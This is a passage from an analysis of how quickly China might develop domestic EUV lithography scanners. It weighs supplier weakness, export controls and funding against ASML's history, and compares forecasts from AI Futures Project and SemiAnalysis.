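China might be faster because it can skip dead ends, such as xenon as a fuel for the light source. It can also hire people from ASML, steal its secrets and use foreign parts while its own suppliers catch up. More capable AI should help with software and simulation. The third phase of China's main chip fund aims to invest $48 billion, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. That is about nine years of ASML's research spending, though the fund has to cover much more than scanners. Chipmakers in China might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, which is more than ASML ships worldwide today.

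China might develop EUV more slowly than ASML did because its suppliers are weaker. ASML could rely on Zeiss for mirrors and TRUMPF for lasers, both leaders in their fields before EUV began. Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the market for DUV resists and have barely started on EUV resists. China's chipmakers are also less experienced, so they may find it harder to tell whether the scanner caused a defective wafer. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring machines make that even harder.

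Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to try domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". Their reluctance matters because ASML's early machines improved largely by running customers' wafers. Export controls may help, because a fab that can't buy an ASML machine has more reason to put up with a poor local one. SMIC's tests of the Yuliangsheng scanner suggest this is starting to happen.

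Money can't easily fix most of the problems on the second list. In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, asked seven experts what China most needed to make chip equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as investment, machines to inspect and blueprints combined.

### How far can one case go?

The main weakness of the EUV forecast, acknowledged in the forecast itself, is that only ASML has ever done this. The ranges come from choosing different start and end dates within that one history, so they don't account for how much a second attempt might differ from the first. A range of 2037 to 2039 therefore looks more precise than it is.

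As a rough check, adding 23 years to the date of High-NA's first designs, 2013, would have predicted production in 2036. Intel used it on some layers in July 2026, about ten years earlier, because ASML and Zeiss already had the light source, the people and the customers. For SMEE, a prediction based on ASML's timing would have been too early, since it should have had a production immersion scanner by now. China's EUV project has some of High-NA's advantages, since the basic design already exists, but its suppliers and customers are more like SMEE's.

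China also needn't repeat all of ASML's 23 years, which include the search for the right kind of light source and up to four years lost to too little funding. The product forecast already starts after most of that search, so it needs correcting only for the funding delay. If a well-funded China avoided that delay completely, the 14-year path would shrink to ten years and the 12-year path to nine, which would move the forecast to 2034 or 2035.

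Another correction makes the estimate later. Researchers in Albany made test chips on one of ASML's demo tools in 2008, whereas China's prototype had only produced light. It would be fairer to compare Albany's date with the year the prototype makes its first working chips, which the government wants to be 2028. Adding 12 years to that gives 2040, or 2037 without the funding gap. If the first chips come in 2030, the dates become 2042 and 2039.

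The corrections roughly cancel, so the late 2030s still seem a reasonable central guess. The mid-2030s are plausible if China's suppliers improve quickly. A date before 2030 would require China to do in a few years, with weaker partners, what took ASML more than a decade.

### Shorter forecasts

Some people expect faster progress. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools.

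His EUV forecast may not conflict with AI Futures Project's. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. If China's machine in 2030 resembles ASML's of 2006, large-scale 5 nm production would follow in 2044 at ASML's pace. If it resembles the NXE:3400B of 2017, production would follow in 2033. The official target of working chips by 2028 is similarly vague, since a laboratory can make a few working chips on a machine unsuited to mass production.

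The disagreement over DUV is more substantial, but it also depends on what the tools can do. By 2030, a scanner that works at 28 nm would fit both forecasts, while one that handles 7 nm in volume would beat AI Futures Project's earliest date by two years. For the five-year plan ending in 2030, senior figures in China's chip industry have suggested a more modest goal of stable production at 14 nm and a trial line at 7 nm using only domestic equipment.

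Even if the faster forecasts are right, a Chinese EUV scanner would mostly shorten SMIC's wait. TSMC and Intel have had EUV for years, and a copy of ASML's low-NA machine wouldn't give them a finer node. China would also need to build many scanners. ASML has already delivered hundreds of low-NA machines and expects to ship about 260 more from 2026 to 2028 if it reaches the 110 it is studying.
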